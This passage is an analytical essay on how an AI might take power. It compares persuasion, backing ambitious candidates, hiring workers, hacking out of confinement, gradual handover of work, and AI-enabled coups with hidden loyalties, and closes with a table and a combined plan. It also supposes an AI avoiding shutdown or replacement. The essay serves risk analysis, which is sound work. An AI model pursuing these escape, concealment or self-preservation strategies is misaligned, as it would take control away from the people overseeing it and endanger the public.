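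The figure may also be going out of date. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) reports that civil resistance had become less effective even before the pandemic, partly because governments had learned to respond better. *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl et al., 2026) finds that the effect of mass mobilisation on transitions to democracy has varied over time.

An AI that talked to every American adult would have to persuade one in 22 of them to protest to bring out 12 million people. The petition experiments produced about one extra signature for every five people, but marching against a government that might arrest you is far harder than signing a petition. A mass movement would probably also need more commitment than one conversation per person can create. An AI could much more easily use a small movement to avoid being switched off than a large one to take power.

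### Backing ambitious people

Elections and coups put a human in office, so an AI might choose ambitious people and help them gain power. People who have debated this plan disagree about whether anyone can capture power so deliberately.

Sceptics compare power to a competitive market. If there were an easy way to take over a country, they argue, somebody would already have used it, and anyone who starts to gain power attracts rivals. People also notice strange events and change their behaviour, whereas a computer with a security flaw stays vulnerable until someone fixes it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* applied this argument to money after another reader worried that an AI that only traded shares could end up with much of the world's wealth. The commenter replied that governments would close the stock markets, or make people buy shares in person, before letting one trader become so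 dominant.

The other side points to Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte, who all took control of large countries with many other ambitious people. On this view, they weren't just lucky, since Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. Lenin failed for a long time until a war gave him an opening. An AI could also wait for a crisis, and it could spread its support over many candidates.

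These examples show that people can capture power in a crisis, which refutes the strongest version of the market argument. But they include only people who succeeded. To know how much ambition and planning helped, we would need to know how many equally ambitious planners failed, and most of those people went unrecorded. If three out of 30 succeeded, an AI that backed a dozen similar people would have about a 72% chance that at least one would win. If three out of 30,000 succeeded, the AI would need to back about 7,000 people to have an even chance. Slightly more than half of the open coup attempts that Albrecht and his co-authors counted failed, even though military officers led all of them.

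The list also leaves out what happened after each man took power. Hitler ruled for 12 years and Bonaparte for about 15 before alliances of other countries removed them. Societies did push back, though slowly and with terrible loss of life. Only Lenin's regime long outlived its founder. An AI doesn't grow old, so it might hold power for longer, but there is little historical evidence about that.

Backing many people raises the risk of exposure. If each of 70 candidates independently has a 1% chance of taking power, there is about an even chance that at least one will. But if each also has a 5% chance of revealing who is helping them, there is a 97% chance that at least one will, and the other 69 would then come under suspicion.

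A candidate who wins may also stop cooperating with the AI. In 1917 the German government let Lenin cross Germany by train, hoping he would take Russia out of the war. He did, but he also supported revolution in Germany. A dictator with an army might decide that he no longer needs the AI that helped him, especially if a rival company offers him another one. To keep his cooperation, the AI has to be, in Bueno de Mesquita's terms, an essential member of his coalition and make sure nobody can replace it.

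If an AI took control of a country before it could run power stations and factories without people, it would still need millions of them to come to work, and they could refuse. It might instead use its influence to get robots built faster, perhaps by convincing everyone that AI was now safe, and take open control only once the robots could do the work.

### Taking power without persuading anyone

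Some people who worry about takeover don't think persuasion is the bottleneck. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers AI that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering, persuasion, and business and military strategy. An AI could therefore be dangerous in his sense even if it were bad at persuasion. He also lists ways such a system might seek power, and several, such as hacking, acquiring money and copying itself, don't require it to change anyone's mind.

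Paying people is the simplest alternative. Suppose a plan needs 1,000 people to rent buildings, move goods and assemble equipment. At $60,000 a year each, they would cost $60 million a year, which a moderately successful company could afford. They would be interchangeable, and none would have to like the AI or even know they worked for one. The Russian research centre that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 had local employees who apparently didn't know who they were working for.

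An AI can pay people to do tasks that look like ordinary jobs, but payment works badly for tasks that look like crimes. Most people will assemble a machine for a normal wage, but few would sabotage a power grid, and some of those who refused would call the police. The AI also needs a way to earn and spend the money. Banks usually check who owns an account, so it may need a human or a company to act for it. It can hire someone for this or find a volunteer among its admirers, and any of thousands of people might be suitable.

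Hacking can give an AI access that it would otherwise need a gatekeeper or an insider to provide. Some persuasion is often still needed, because many attacks begin with a message that tricks an employee into clicking a link. But the attacker usually needs to trick only one employee out of hundreds, so ordinary persuasive skill and many attempts are enough. Hacking is much less useful for controlling people. An AI that broke into an army's computers could read its orders and perhaps forge some, but the soldiers could still check with their commander in person. A hacker can also lose everything it has gained if somebody notices and disconnects the machine.

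An AI might also gain power because people find it useful and give it more and more to do. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they depend on humans. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so neither can ignore people for long. If AI does most of the work, a state could collect its taxes from AI companies and defend itself with machines, so it would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Each employer or official who hands over a task may have a good reason. This can happen without any AI planning it, and it doesn't depend on any one person's consent.

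People could object before it was too late, since they would still have votes for much of this process and some would own the AI companies. But a company that refused to automate might lose its customers to one that did, and a country might worry about falling behind its rivals, so even people who disliked the direction could keep automating. The result is a takeover only if people want control back and can't get it.

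Persuasion could still speed up such a handover, and so might the kind of drift that worries Altman. Raising trust by a few points across a large population could help, even though an increase that small would be useless for recruiting a general.

### How automation shrinks the coalition

Automation could also make a sudden seizure of power easier. Today, according to Davidson, a leader who wants to escape legal limits has to rely on many other people. He has to invent justifications that his supporters can accept, and some supporters will still refuse to do the worst things. Even after a successful coup, the rest of society has to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because of widespread dissatisfaction. If AI systems could do the work of unwilling officials and soldiers, such a government might be able to stay in power.

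As a rough formula:

willing people needed = people needed today × (1 − share of the work that loyal machines can do)

If a ruler needs 100,000 willing soldiers and police officers today, he would need 10,000 once machines could do 90% of the work, and 1,000 once they could do 99%. At that point a general strike or a march by 3.5% of the population might be much less effective, because the government wouldn't depend on the people taking part.

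Davidson wrote the report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They worry about AI systems that leaders openly make loyal to themselves, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to powerful AI. Davidson told Filan that it could be enough for 10% of the systems to secretly support a coup if the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. A coup needs most of the army to do nothing, which designers might think is the safe choice.

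These are mainly scenarios in which humans seize power. But a commenter on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempted such a coup would also make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power, because they would have to trust the AI to carry it out and couldn't easily use other humans to control it. This seems right. If the machines that replaced 99,000 soldiers shared a hidden goal, the AI wouldn't have to win over any of those soldiers. It would only need governments to buy the machines, which they might do for ordinary military reasons.

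### The routes compared

The table assumes that most work still depends on people. The numbers for the company and the paid workforce are guesses, and the figure of a tenth of an army is Davidson's illustration.

| Route | Who must cooperate | Key or interchangeable? | What they must do | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release by a gatekeeper | One person, or nobody if the AI can hack its way out | Key | Break a rule and risk their job | Skill, or neither if it hacks |
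| Capture of an AI company | Perhaps 5 to 20 leaders, plus staff who keep working | Leaders are key; staff become easier to replace as AI improves | Leaders give up authority; staff don't revolt | Skill, but less if leaders already trust the AI |
| Military coup | A few commanders and perhaps a tenth of the army | Commanders are key; most others are interchangeable | Plotters risk their lives; the rest stand aside | Skill to recruit commanders, then control of information |
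| Election | One candidate and enough swing voters, from thousands to millions | Candidate is key; voters are interchangeable | Vote | Numbers, if the race is close |
| Mass movement | About 12 million people in the US at 3.5% | Mostly interchangeable | Protest repeatedly, perhaps at some risk | Numbers, plus lasting commitment |
| Hired or recruited workforce | Dozens to thousands | Interchangeable | Ordinary work, or riskier favours from volunteers | Money for employees; numbers for finding volunteers |
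| Gradual handover | Millions of users, managers and officials | Interchangeable | Use AI and don't object | Neither; usefulness and competition |

An AI could combine several of these routes. It might hack its way out, hire people for physical work, and wait while governments and companies gave its copies more to do. No step in that plan requires persuading one particular person to do something dangerous. But the plan could take years, and it fails if the developer replaces the AI with a different model before then. An AI with less time may have to try to persuade the gatekeeper, the chief executive or the general, and exceptional persuasive skill matters most with them.
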